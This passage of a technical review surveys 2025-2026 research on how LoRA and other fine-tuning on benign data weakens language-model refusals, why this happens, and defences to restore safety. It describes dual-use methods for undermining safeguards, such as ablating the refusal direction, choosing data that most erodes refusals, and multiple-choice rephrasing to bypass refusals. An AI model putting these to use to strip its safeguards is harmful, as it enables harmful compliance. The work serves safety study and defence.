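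Both models are now obsolete, and the main Llama-2 results come from full fine-tuning. The experiment showed that the problem exists, but we can infer little from it about how a LoRA adapter will affect a current model.

### LoRA adapters on newer models

In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on four newer models that already followed instructions, using up to five harmless datasets for one epoch (one pass through the data). They averaged the refusal rate over seven benchmarks of harmful requests. The table gives that average before training and the change afterwards in percentage points.

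| Base model | Refusal rate before | Mathematics | Code | Dolly | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

The refusal rate fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Training on mathematics made little difference to any model, while training on Dolly lowered every model's rate by at least 26 percentage points. Training on code had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B, but it cut the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.2-3B refused from 78.1% to 13.6%. A company that knew only that its contractor had trained "on code" could not have predicted which of these results it would get.

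Fine-tuning on company data can also greatly reduce strong refusals of unsafe requests. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real message pairs from a booking service's customer support. One version of the data had personal information removed, one kept it, and one kept it but swapped the roles of the two speakers. On SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests in 44 categories, the average rate of strong refusals across models fell from 42.6% before training to single digits afterwards.

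The damage was worst when the training data contained personal information. Removing names and addresses, which a company may have to do for privacy anyway, therefore seems to limit the drift. It does not prevent the drift entirely, since fine-tuning on booking messages made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests in general.

*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models on harmless data translated across nine languages. The effect on safety depended heavily on the languages of both the training data and the test, and in some settings the rate of compliance with adversarial prompts rose fourfold. Scores for general ability did not track these changes. An insurer that trains a model on French letters but tests refusals only in English could easily miss changes in safety that its French-speaking customers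 will encounter.

Drift also affects behaviour that refusal tests don't cover. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) compares ways of choosing training examples. Training on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises, made a model better at Python but raised its stereotype bias score under every baseline selection method. Training for medical exam questions lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, again under every baseline.

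Fine-tuning on harmless data damages safety much less than fine-tuning on harmful data of the same kind. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), training on subtly harmful medical advice moved two models towards self-interested behaviour and harmful compliance far more than training on correct medical advice did.

### Medical, legal and financial models

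When researchers train their own adapters, the results may depend on an unusual choice of settings, so models that people already use are a useful check. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100 models, including widely deployed medical and legal models, controlled adaptations of open models, and the base models, using general safety benchmarks and field-specific benchmarks.

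Harmless fine-tuning produced large changes in measured safety, but not in a consistent direction. Models frequently improved on one test and got worse on another. The base model's safety results are therefore a poor guide to the adapted model's safety, and a single new test may not be a good guide either. These results are the broadest evidence on ordinary fine-tuning, and they don't support the conclusion many people drew from Qi and colleagues, that fine-tuning simply makes models less safe.

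*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with their base models as controllers for a robot that attends patients. Medical training did not significantly improve safety overall. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. For MedGemma, the result depended on model size.

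The study concludes that medical fine-tuning can preserve safety but has to be designed to do so. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot show which part of UltraMedical's training helped, because these medical models come from different developers who used different data and methods. For a hospital, the practical point is that a model with more medical knowledge is not necessarily safer.

A general benchmark can also miss failures that matter in a particular industry. Seth and colleagues trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but its refusal rate on adversarial prompts about fair lending fell from 8.3% to zero. The share of responses that justified a decision by a protected attribute, such as sex or religion, rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

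All the lending percentages are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that the test had only 24 prompts. If so, refusals fell from two to none and biased responses rose from 16 to 23. The drop in refusals is too small to mean much, but the rise in biased responses is harder to dismiss. The original model was already unfit for lending decisions, though its 91.5% score alone would not have revealed this.

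### Cases where measured safety improved

Vishnubhotla and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada report the clearest improvements. They object that safety researchers often choose training settings arbitrarily, whereas a real organisation would choose those that give the best results on its task. They therefore trained four models on four datasets whose answers a program can check, plus a cleaned subset of Alpaca. For each combination of model and dataset, they tried ranks 16 and 64, adapted either two attention matrices per layer or all the linear layers, and trained for five epochs.

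They asked the models 1,840 harmful questions from four benchmarks and had Llama Guard 3, a Meta content classifier, label each answer safe or unsafe. The table gives the share labelled unsafe. For each adapted model, it uses the version with the highest task accuracy, which an organisation would most likely deploy.

| Base model | Before | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Science with reasoning | Multiple choice (ARC) | True or false (BoolQ) |
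|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

The harmfulness rate fell in five of the 16 cases, three of which involve Qwen3-4B. That model started with by far the highest rate, 27%, so it had more room to improve than Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 5.1%.

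Longer training also seemed to help, as harmfulness generally rose during the first two epochs and came back down later. Vishnubhotla and colleagues say the reason is not yet clear. Their finding may partly explain why Seth and colleagues, who stopped after one epoch, saw so many declines in safety.

Neither pattern always holds. Qwen3-4B started with the lowest refusal rate of the four models Seth and colleagues trained, but it never improved, and it lost 31 points on Dolly. More epochs did not help in an earlier study by the same Canadian group, which measured compliance instead of harmful content.

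### Incoherent answers that count as unsafe

Two of the worst figures in the table, 48.7% and 35.8%, come from Qwen models trained on ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. A model trained on ARC learns to reply with a single letter, and it can end up replying that way to anything, including a request for help with a crime.

An answer of "C" contains nothing that would help someone commit a crime, but Llama Guard labelled many such answers unsafe, probably because they are unlike the conversations it was trained on. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also measured how coherent the answers were by calculating their perplexity with GPT-2, an older language model. The share of Qwen3-4B's answers that Llama Guard labelled harmful rose with their perplexity, so the classifier counted a loss of ability as a loss of safety.

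This does not prove that the model is safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite work showing that rewriting a harmful request as a multiple-choice question can get past a model's refusals. A model trained to pick letters might well answer such a question correctly. The percentage from the ordinary safety benchmark therefore provides no useful evidence either way.

Training on true-or-false questions caused similar problems, so the low figure of 5.2% for Qwen3-4B on BoolQ is also suspect. Without the ARC and BoolQ columns, eight results remain, and harmfulness rose in four and fell in four. The largest rise was 1.8 points, about 34 answers out of 1,840, while the largest fall was 18.5 points. These figures alone do not show that ordinary fine-tuning makes models less safe.

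### Judges and benchmarks that give different results

The choice of judge affects measured safety even when the answers are coherent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also scored their Alpaca-trained models with the SORRY-Bench judge, which scores whether the model carried out the request rather than whether the content is harmful. Compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates, so some answers complied with the request but contained nothing that Llama Guard classified as harmful.

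For Llama-3.2-1B, the two measures often moved in opposite directions. Between the first and fifth epochs, its harmfulness rate fell while its compliance rate rose overall. The model's safety could therefore appear to be recovering or still declining, depending on the measure used. The two measures agreed more closely for larger models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suspect this is because small models write less coherent answers.

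Changing the questions can also reverse the conclusion. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B had a harmfulness rate well below the base model's on SORRY-Bench, but above it on a set of 500 questions selected for clearly harmful intent. Llama Guard judged both sets. Averaging the benchmarks would hide the increase on the clearly harmful questions.

Seth and colleagues found an even wider gap in one of their medical models, an adapted Llama-3.1-8B. It refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but 22.1% of those in AdvBench, both widely used benchmarks. A developer's decision to approve the model could therefore depend on which benchmark they ran. Their average over seven benchmarks reduces the influence of any single one but hides disagreements this large.

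The refusal average is also limited because a model that refuses everything would score 100%. Seth and colleagues therefore report separately how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound alarming, and they warn against treating a high refusal rate as proof of safety.

### Random variation between runs

In an earlier paper, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, the Canadian group (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) tested how minor changes to fine-tuning affect measured safety. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on an equally large subset of Alpaca. They repeated each run five times with different random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the training examples, and saved a version after every epoch. They then measured compliance with the 440 basic requests in SORRY-Bench.

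In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained on Dolly for four epochs complied with 73% or 82% of the 440 requests depending on the seed, even though the data and settings were identical. That is a difference of about 40 requests, and researchers who train only once can't know which end of the range they got.

Repeating the test on the same finished model also gave different scores. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0.7, the scores varied enough to affect how a researcher might interpret them, and they generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased average compliance in the Llama models but had no clear effect on Mistral's.

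Despite this variation, compliance rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset. Further training either raised it more or left it at the higher level.

Fraser and colleagues also ran a control in which Llama-3.2-1B wrote its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions and was then trained on those answers, with the same LoRA set-up and compression. Harmful compliance rose far less than it did with the original answers, and with Dolly it fell slightly after the first epoch. Most of the drift therefore seems to come from the unfamiliar content or style of the data rather than from training an adapter in itself.

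It is somewhat unclear which models Fraser and colleagues started with. The paper describes both as instruction-tuned, but it links to Hugging Face versions that lack "Instruct" in their names and have only been pretrained. The links may be imprecise. If the team did use the pretrained versions, the models had little safety training to lose, and part of the rise in compliance could be the models learning to follow instructions.

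### Which findings hold up

The best-supported finding is that training on general instruction data makes models refuse less. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that safety worsened after training on such data, Fraser and colleagues found that compliance rose with every seed, and Seth and colleagues found that refusals fell by 26 to 44 points in all four models they trained on Dolly. Dolly and Alpaca contain answers in ordinary prose, so the models are unlikely to have lost the ability to write sentences. The doubt about the base models in the Canadian study does not affect the other two studies.

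The nine-point gap between seeds roughly indicates how large an effect must be for a single run to establish it. The gap comes from one small model and one benchmark, so it isn't a proper margin of error for other studies. Still, 11 of the 16 changes that Seth and colleagues report are larger than nine points, and the biggest is about seven times as large. The changes after mathematics training are smaller, from zero to 5.6 points, so they are equally weak evidence that mathematics data harms safety and that it is safe to use.

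These results mostly concern refusals, and the evidence that answers become more dangerous is less consistent. Fraser and colleagues scored answers to requests for hate speech with Google's Perspective API, which estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. Training on Dolly raised both the average and maximum toxicity of Mistral's compliant answers. Llama complied more often after the training, but the average toxicity of its compliant answers changed much less, and some were essentially harmless.

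Incoherence doesn't explain the improvement in Qwen3-4B after mathematics training either, because the model still had to write out worked solutions. The fall from 27% to 8.5% is also too large to attribute to a few unlucky answers. But only one judge scored it, and the other Canadian results show that a second judge could disagree, so improvements need to be measured as carefully as declines.

These measurement problems make it more important to test each adapted model, because the available evidence does not let developers predict how a given type of training data will change measured safety, even for two models from the same family. If a developer could rely on code data lowering the safety score by 20 points and mathematics data lowering it by three, it could skip the test.

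### LoRA compared with other methods

In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 50,000 adapter configurations on Hugging Face and found that about 96% were for LoRA. They then tested whether the choice of method affects safety, using LoRA, IA3, prompt tuning and the closely related P-tuning. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two popular collections of harmless conversations, and tested the resulting 235 variants on 11 categories of safety hazard and nine kinds of social bias.

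LoRA and IA3 generally harmed safety and fairness scores less, and sometimes improved them. Prompt tuning and P-tuning lowered these scores more often. They don't change the base model's weights, but the vectors they learn still influence every answer the model gives.

The base model also made a large difference. Llama-3-8B was comparatively stable, Qwen2.5-7B improved a little, Gemma-7B lost the most safety, and Mistral-7B varied most. Mistral's developer had stated that its model had no moderation mechanism, so fine-tuning probably had less safety training to disturb. These rankings do not carry over to newer releases. In experiments by Seth and colleagues, the two Llama models had the largest declines on every dataset shared by all four models except mathematics, where the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost less than Qwen.

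Taraghi and colleagues also trained 96 models on code. Overall safety fell relative to the base models, but they found no significant difference in safety when they matched these runs with the conversational ones. Seth and colleagues, by contrast, found that the kind of data mattered a great deal. The two studies used different models, datasets and tests, so they don't establish whether code is generally riskier than conversation.

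A method can also look safer because it has learned less from the training data. To test whether LoRA preserves safety better than full fine-tuning, researchers would need to train models with both methods to the same task accuracy on the same harmless data, then compare their harmful responses. None of the three studies allows this comparison. Taraghi and colleagues did not include full fine-tuning, and the Canadian studies used only LoRA on their open models, although Vishnubhotla and colleagues did choose the versions they compared by task accuracy.

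Other evidence is mixed. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at matched accuracy and found that LoRA usually forgot less, but they used a small classification model that had no refusal behaviour to lose. Taraghi and colleagues cite a report by Qi and colleagues that some parameter-efficient methods may disrupt safety more than full fine-tuning does. Cost may be a good reason for an organisation to choose LoRA, but the evidence does not yet show that LoRA preserves safety training better.

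## Why safety training gives way, and methods for preserving it

Neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning protects refusals, because the training objective rewards only good answers to the new examples. This explains why safety training can weaken, but not why a few thousand harmless examples can undo so much of it while the model keeps most of its other abilities. Researchers have proposed at least five explanations. Several could be true at once, because they concern different things (the words of an answer, the weights, the training data).

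### Safety in the first words of an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it, so an answer that opens with "I cannot" usually goes on to refuse, and one that opens with "Here are" usually complies. Later work by Qi and colleagues proposed that safety training mostly changes these openings, and called the result shallow safety alignment. If so, ordinary instruction data could weaken refusals even if it contains nothing harmful, because it teaches a model to start answering straight away.

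In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on harmful questions and ranked tokens by how much more probable the instruction-tuned version made them. The top ten included "I", "cannot" and "provide". The researchers then raised the scores of the top 50 tokens at every step as Qwen2.5-7B generated its answers. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. When they raised the scores of 50 random tokens instead, the rate was 35.0%.

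This result is limited evidence, since pushing a model towards "I cannot" will probably make it refuse harmless requests too. Banning the 50 tokens raised the attack success rate only to 41.5%, so the model still avoided a harmful answer more than half the time. The training results are better evidence. When the team fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version on data that included harmful examples, its scores for the safety tokens fell sharply in the first four positions of the answer, and the model became less safe.

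This account explains the effects of harmless data less well. Worked solutions to mathematics problems also start straight away, yet Seth and colleagues found that fine-tuning on mathematics data barely lowered refusals.

### A small set of weights or directions

Another possibility is that safety depends on a small part of the network, which a small update can damage. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect.

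Researchers have also found a refusal direction in activations, the numbers that pass between layers. They compute it by averaging the activations for harmful prompts and subtracting the average for harmless prompts. Removing this direction from the activations suppresses refusals, and adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests.

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-2-7B-Chat with a medical model fine-tuned from it. Harmful and harmless prompts were harder to tell apart in the medical model's activations. At layer 13, the refusal signal was about a quarter weaker, and almost all of that loss came from earlier layers rather than from the changed weights in layer 13 itself.

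*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) places the damage later in the network. It reports that the model's internal representation of safety survives harmless fine-tuning, but that the late layers stop turning it into a refusal. The two results may differ simply because they come from different models. In both, the fine-tuned model retains some ability to recognise a harmful request, which is encouraging for attempts to repair it.

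Researchers disagree about whether safety occupies its own directions. *LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety lies in a low-rank subspace (the set of all combinations of a few directions) that is separate from general ability and stays stable during fine-tuning. Seth and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found safety and capability updates could not be separated in this way. If that study is right, a method that protects the safety directions will also block part of what the new task needs.

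### Similar data and the safe basin

In a 2025 analysis, Hsiung and others linked the loss of safety to similarity between the fine-tuning data and the safety-training data. On this similarity account, similar examples would presumably change the same parts of the model and overwrite what it learned in safety training. Springer and colleagues object that similar-looking tasks can have very different effects on safety.

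*When Safety Routing Breaks* found that examples whose gradients conflict with the directions that matter for safety are enough to cause a collapse, but that a collapse can also happen without them. Removing these outliers, which some think cause most of the damage, therefore doesn't make a dataset safe.

In the safe-basin account, safety depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights. The released model, on this account, lies in a region of weight space where safety holds. Small moves in any direction do little harm, but safety falls quickly once the weights leave the region.

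Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked how weights changed during training. They made two reference models from the same starting model, a safer one trained on preference data and a harmful one trained on unsafe answers. Subtracting the starting model's weights from each reference model's weights gave them a safety direction and a danger direction. They then trained LoRA adapters on harmless data and measured, at each step, how far the weights had moved along each direction.

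Training Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly moved its weights steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. In the first phase, movement along the danger direction rose from 0 to about 6, while the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1, as one would expect at the edge of a basin. Llama-3.1-8B's safety score declined more evenly when the model was trained on Alpaca, so the edge isn't always sharp.

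Some of the movement in the "danger direction" could reflect the type of training rather than harm. The team made the harmful model by training it to reproduce example answers, and the harmless runs used the same kind of training, but the safer model was made with preference optimisation.

### The geometric argument

In a model with billions of weights, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. If safety depends on 100 directions out of 3 billion, a random update has about one thirty-millionth of its squared length along them. Harmless fine-tuning should therefore barely change the weights along the safety directions, and several defences try to ensure this by removing any part of the update that points along them.

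Springer and colleagues argue that an update which starts out perpendicular to the safety directions need not stay so, because the gradient changes as the weights move. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, H the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes, and t the training time. Early in training, the weights have moved by approximately

−tg + (t²/2)Hg

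If g is perpendicular to the safety directions, the first term does no harm, but the second term can still point along them, and it grows with the square of time.

A model with two weights shows how fine-tuning can change a safety weight whose gradient starts at zero. Suppose x matters for the task and y for safety, the fine-tuning loss is −x + xy, and both weights start at zero. The initial gradient is (−1, 0), so training at first changes only x. But the gradient for y equals x, so y begins to fall as x grows. After time t, x has risen by about t and y has fallen by about t²/2.

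The damage to safety grows with the square of the movement in y, and therefore with the fourth power of training time. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. This could explain why a model seems unharmed for a while and then fails suddenly.

The mathematics is sound, but it applies only if safety depends on a few sharply curved directions, the first update is nearly perpendicular to them, and the second-order term pushes towards them. Springer and colleagues confirmed the first condition on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, by measuring which weight changes most affect the probability of safe answers. They did not calculate the second-order term, which takes too much computation for models of this size, so the distinctive part of the theory remains untested.

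A simpler overlap score measures how much of the finished update lies along the sensitive directions. Under full fine-tuning, it separated most of the harmful datasets from the harmless ones. Under LoRA, it did not clearly track harm, possibly because of intruder dimensions. Because the score requires a finished update, it can't be used to identify harmful datasets before training.

Their results are also milder than "inevitable" suggests. Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 on their five-point harmfulness scale before training and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or mathematics, although they write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. With the same mathematics data, Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 1.24 to 3.63.

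### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Much of the evidence fits more than one account. Fraser and colleagues found that a model trained on its own answers lost much less safety than one trained on the original answers. The safe-basin account predicts this result, because a model needs only small changes to reproduce its own answers. The result also fits the first-words account, because the model's own answers keep its usual openings.

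A better experiment would train copies of one model on different harmless datasets and stop each run when the weights had moved the same distance. If distance matters, all the copies should lose about the same amount of safety. If similarity matters, the copy trained on the data most like the safety training should lose the most.

The researchers could then begin each damaged model's answers with the first few words of a refusal. If the damage is confined to the opening, the model should go on to refuse. If it writes "I cannot help with that" and then helps anyway, the damage extends beyond the opening. They could also copy a small set of safety-related weights back from the base model. If those weights are responsible, this should restore refusals, while copying back the same number of randomly chosen weights should not.

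If the geometric argument is right, movement along the safety directions should be close to zero at first and then grow with the square of training time. A defence that blocks a fixed set of directions should therefore work early and fail later, while one that recalculates them during training should last longer. If the safety subspace stays stable, as Zhou and colleagues claim, the fixed defence should keep working. Comparing the two defences over a long training run would show which account is right.

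### Choosing the training data

The earliest opportunity to prevent damage is before training, by leaving out the examples most likely to cause it. Toxicity filters can't find them, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues developed SQSD, which scores each example by the weight change it would cause:

score(z) = Σₘ [cos(ΔWₘ, Dₘ) − cos(ΔWₘ, Sₘ)]

For each adapted matrix m, ΔWₘ is the change from one training step on example z, and Dₘ and Sₘ are the danger and safety directions. A high score means the example pushes the weights more towards the harmful reference model than towards the safer one.

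The team tested the scores by ranking the Dolly examples and training Qwen3-8B on five groups of 1,000, from highest to lowest risk. The attack success rates were 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%. A competing method separated the highest- and lowest-risk groups more widely, at 84.2% and 1.1%, but put the middle groups in the wrong order.

Scores from the 8-billion-parameter model also ranked the data correctly for a 32-billion-parameter one, so a team could do the scoring with a smaller model. However, the method requires training a harmful model to obtain the danger direction, and an attacker could use the same ranking to find the innocent-looking examples that do the most damage.

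*SAFE-DRIFT* selects data under a drift budget. The user supplies a small set of examples of the target task and a set of reference prompts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. The method calculates an ideal update, proportional to

−(F + αI)⁻¹g

and then picks the training examples whose combined gradients come closest to it. Here g is the gradient for the target task, I is the identity matrix, and F measures how strongly each direction affects the model's answers to the reference prompts. If two directions help the task equally but have F values of 99 and 0, then with α = 1 the ideal update moves a hundred times less along the first.

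For small updates, a budget of 0.02 limits the average rise in the probability of any chosen set of bad answers to about 10 percentage points. This limit is guaranteed only for prompts like those in the reference set. It also relies on measurements that are taken at the start of training and not updated as training proceeds, a practice that Springer and colleagues warn about.

### Constraints during training

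A team that controls the training run can build the protection into it. SaLoRA, a 2025 variant of LoRA, does this inside the adapter. It uses harmful prompts to find the output directions a layer relies on when handling them, then builds a matrix that removes those directions. The trained update passes through this matrix, so it can't change that layer's output along the protected directions. The geometric argument is still a reason for caution, because later layers receive altered inputs and the matrix stays fixed during training.

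PACT, which Wang, Shi and colleagues propose, constrains the model's output probabilities rather than its weights. It runs each training example through both the model being fine-tuned and a frozen copy of the original. It adds a penalty to the usual task loss when the two models' probabilities differ on the 50 safety tokens, but not when they differ on other tokens.

Harmful training examples cause a problem here because the frozen copy also processes the harmful answer and becomes less likely to refuse partway through it. PACT therefore runs the frozen copy a second time without the user's question, and gives that output more weight when the example seems to be suppressing refusals. When the training data included harmful examples, this step cut the attack success rate on HarmBench from 51.5% to 10.5%, the largest gain from any part of the design.

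These constraints reduce task performance. When Wang, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to classify harmless news articles, accuracy was 88.6% with PACT and 90.9% without it. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which is designed to preserve the geometry of refusals during training, reports similar losses of 1.7 points on medical questions and 2.3 on general instructions. It preserved refusals much better than plain LoRA, which had attack success rates of 34.5% to 39.5% after training on the general instructions.

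### Repairing a model after training

Organisations often receive an adapter that someone else has trained, and can only try to repair it. The simplest method is task arithmetic. They give a copy of the base model extra safety training, then subtract the base model's weights from the copy's. The difference is a safety vector, which they multiply by a chosen factor and add to the fine-tuned model's weights.

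SafeLoRA changes the adapter's own update. For each layer, it computes V, the aligned model's weights minus the unaligned model's weights. Usually these are the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions of the same model. It then projects the LoRA update onto the directions in V:

ΔW′ = CΔW

where C is VVᵀ, suitably scaled, so the strongest directions in V count most. If V had only one direction and the update lay at 60 degrees to it, the projection would keep half the update's length. SafeLoRA replaces the update only in layers where the original and the projection differ by more than a threshold.

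V contains everything that changed between the two versions, including how to follow instructions and format answers, so it represents safety only roughly. SafeLoRA keeps the part of an update that lies along its alignment directions, whereas SaLoRA removes the part that lies along its safety directions. The two methods find their directions differently, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but "safety subspace" doesn't yet have one agreed meaning.

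Zhou and colleagues' low-rank safety fusion (LSSF) adds only part of a safety vector. They train the safe model on 500 harmful questions and answers, and reverse the resulting weight change to get the safety vector δ. They run the safe model on 128 harmful questions that it refuses, find the leading directions in each layer's output, and build a projection P that keeps only those directions. The repaired weights are the fine-tuned weights plus αPδ. The projection is meant to discard parts of δ that would harm other abilities.

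After LoRA training on news classification, Qwen2.5-7B refused only 9% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. LSSF raised the refusal rate to 100%, while classification accuracy stayed at about 92%. The 9% figure is surprising because Wang, Shi and colleagues trained the same model on harmless examples from the same news dataset and found almost no loss of safety. The two groups may have used different data or settings. Some of the responses counted as failures may also have been news categories such as "Sports", which neither refuse a harmful request nor help with it.

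SafeMERGE checks how closely each layer's update agrees with a safety subspace. If a layer deviates, SafeMERGE blends it with the corresponding layer of a safer model. The other layers keep their new weights, which can preserve most of the task training.

Chhabra and colleagues use the refusal direction itself. Their method, SPECTRA, changes a layer's weights so that its output h becomes

h + βr, with β = α rᵀΠh

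where r is the base model's refusal direction and Π keeps only the part of the output that is typical of harmful prompts. A harmful prompt should give a large β and a strong push towards refusal, and a harmless one should give a β near zero. On a public finance model built on Gemma 2, the attack success rate on harmful financial requests fell from 71.8% to 7.0%. The results for Llama 2 models were weaker. One strong attack still worked 43% of the time on the legal model, down from 66%.

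They also gave the repaired models 1,000 harmless instructions. SPECTRA raised the rate of mistaken refusals by 0.2 percentage points on average, and SafeMERGE raised it by 15. A team testing its own method has more reason to tune it well than to tune a competitor's, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

### Repairs that refuse more than the original

Seth and colleagues built the SafeTune library to run many of these methods under the same tests. The table shows the average refusal rates they report for one method of each kind. SafeGrad repeats the fine-tuning from the base model and removes the part of each training step that conflicts with safety. NPO trains the fine-tuned model further to make harmful answers less likely.

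| Model and training data | Before fine-tuning | After | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Task arithmetic takes seconds and did well when the damage was slight, but methods that involve training did better on badly damaged models, though they take much longer. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

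Nine of the twelve repaired models refuse more often than the original model did. That might be an improvement, or the repairs may have made the models refuse harmless requests too, which this comparison doesn't measure. It's safer to describe these methods as increasing refusals than as restoring the original behaviour.

Repairs can also destroy the ability that fine-tuning was meant to teach. One method, SCRUB, reduced a mathematics model's GSM8K score to zero. Training with SafeGrad, by contrast, produced a GSM8K score 8.9 points higher than unprotected training did.

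### The clinical assistant

Seth and colleagues' medical example shows how much the strength of a repair matters. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 doctor-patient conversations, then tried three repairs, adjusting each separately. MedMCQA is a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

| Model | Refusals, HarmBench | Refusals, AdvBench | Accuracy, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
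| Original | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
| Task arithmetic, strength 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| RESTA, strength 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |
| SafeMERGE | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |

After fine-tuning, the model's refusals on HarmBench fell by 29.5 points, and it began to explain how to make illegal drugs. Its medical accuracy fell by 1.9 points, so a hospital that checked only that might well have approved the model.

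Task arithmetic and SafeMERGE both brought refusals back to 72.0%, recovering about half of what the model had lost. SafeMERGE did better on the other two tests and took 4.3 seconds. RESTA, which also adds a safety vector, lowered medical accuracy and made refusals on AdvBench worse than doing nothing.

In a separate run, the team applied task arithmetic at full strength without adjusting it. Refusals fell to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%, below the score of about 25% expected from random guessing on MedMCQA's four-option questions. A safety patch can break a model just as any other weight update can. Here, the safety vector had apparently pushed the weights so far that the model stopped working properly, much as Xie and Alanwar's adapters did at excessive strength.

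Even the better repairs improved only some answers. When asked about removing controlled drugs from a hospital cabinet without a record, the fine-tuned model repeated a stock sentence about regulations before repair and refused clearly afterwards. Its answers to other test questions did not improve. The example comes from the library's developers and covers one small model, so the 72% figure is no guide to what another clinic would get. The failed run is more useful because it shows that anyone who repairs a model has to repeat both the safety tests and the task tests afterwards.

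### Protection while the model is running

An operator can also intervene while the model writes its answer, without changing the weights. Steering does this by adding a vector, such as the refusal direction, to the activations. Applying it to every request can make a model useless. In Chhabra and colleagues' tests, one such method raised mistaken refusals by 94 percentage points.

A gated safety adapter is meant to switch on only for suspicious requests. The server first runs a small classifier on the request or on the model's early activations. If the classifier flags the request, the server attaches a second adapter trained to refuse or answer safely. Otherwise, the server uses the ordinary task adapter. Because the safety adapter is separate, the operator can update or remove it without retraining anything else.

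If the gate misses a harmful request, the model has no extra protection, and if it flags a harmless one, the result is a needless refusal. CAST, which gates a steering vector in this way, still raised mistaken refusals by 62 points in the same tests, where a competitor again chose the settings. An operator that uses a gate also has to record its version and threshold, since two servers with identical weights can behave differently if their gates differ.

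Seth and colleagues combined a weight repair with steering on their credit-risk assistant. Strong steering in the late layers badly damaged the assistant's work, so they used weaker steering in the early layers. The refusal rate on general harmful requests rose to 97.5%, above the original 91.5%. But on the fair-lending prompts, 83.3% of responses still justified decisions by a protected attribute, compared with 66.7% before any fine-tuning.

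### When the training data is harmful

All these methods preserve safety more easily when the data is harmless. Wang, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 news-classification examples and replaced 0%, 5% or 10% of them with harmful ones. Of two other training-stage defences, Constrained SFT limits how far the model's predictions move from the original model's, and AsFT discourages weight changes that point away from the alignment direction. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench, where the original model's rate was 7.0%.

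| Defence | No harmful data | 5% harmful | 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 93.0% | 95.0% |
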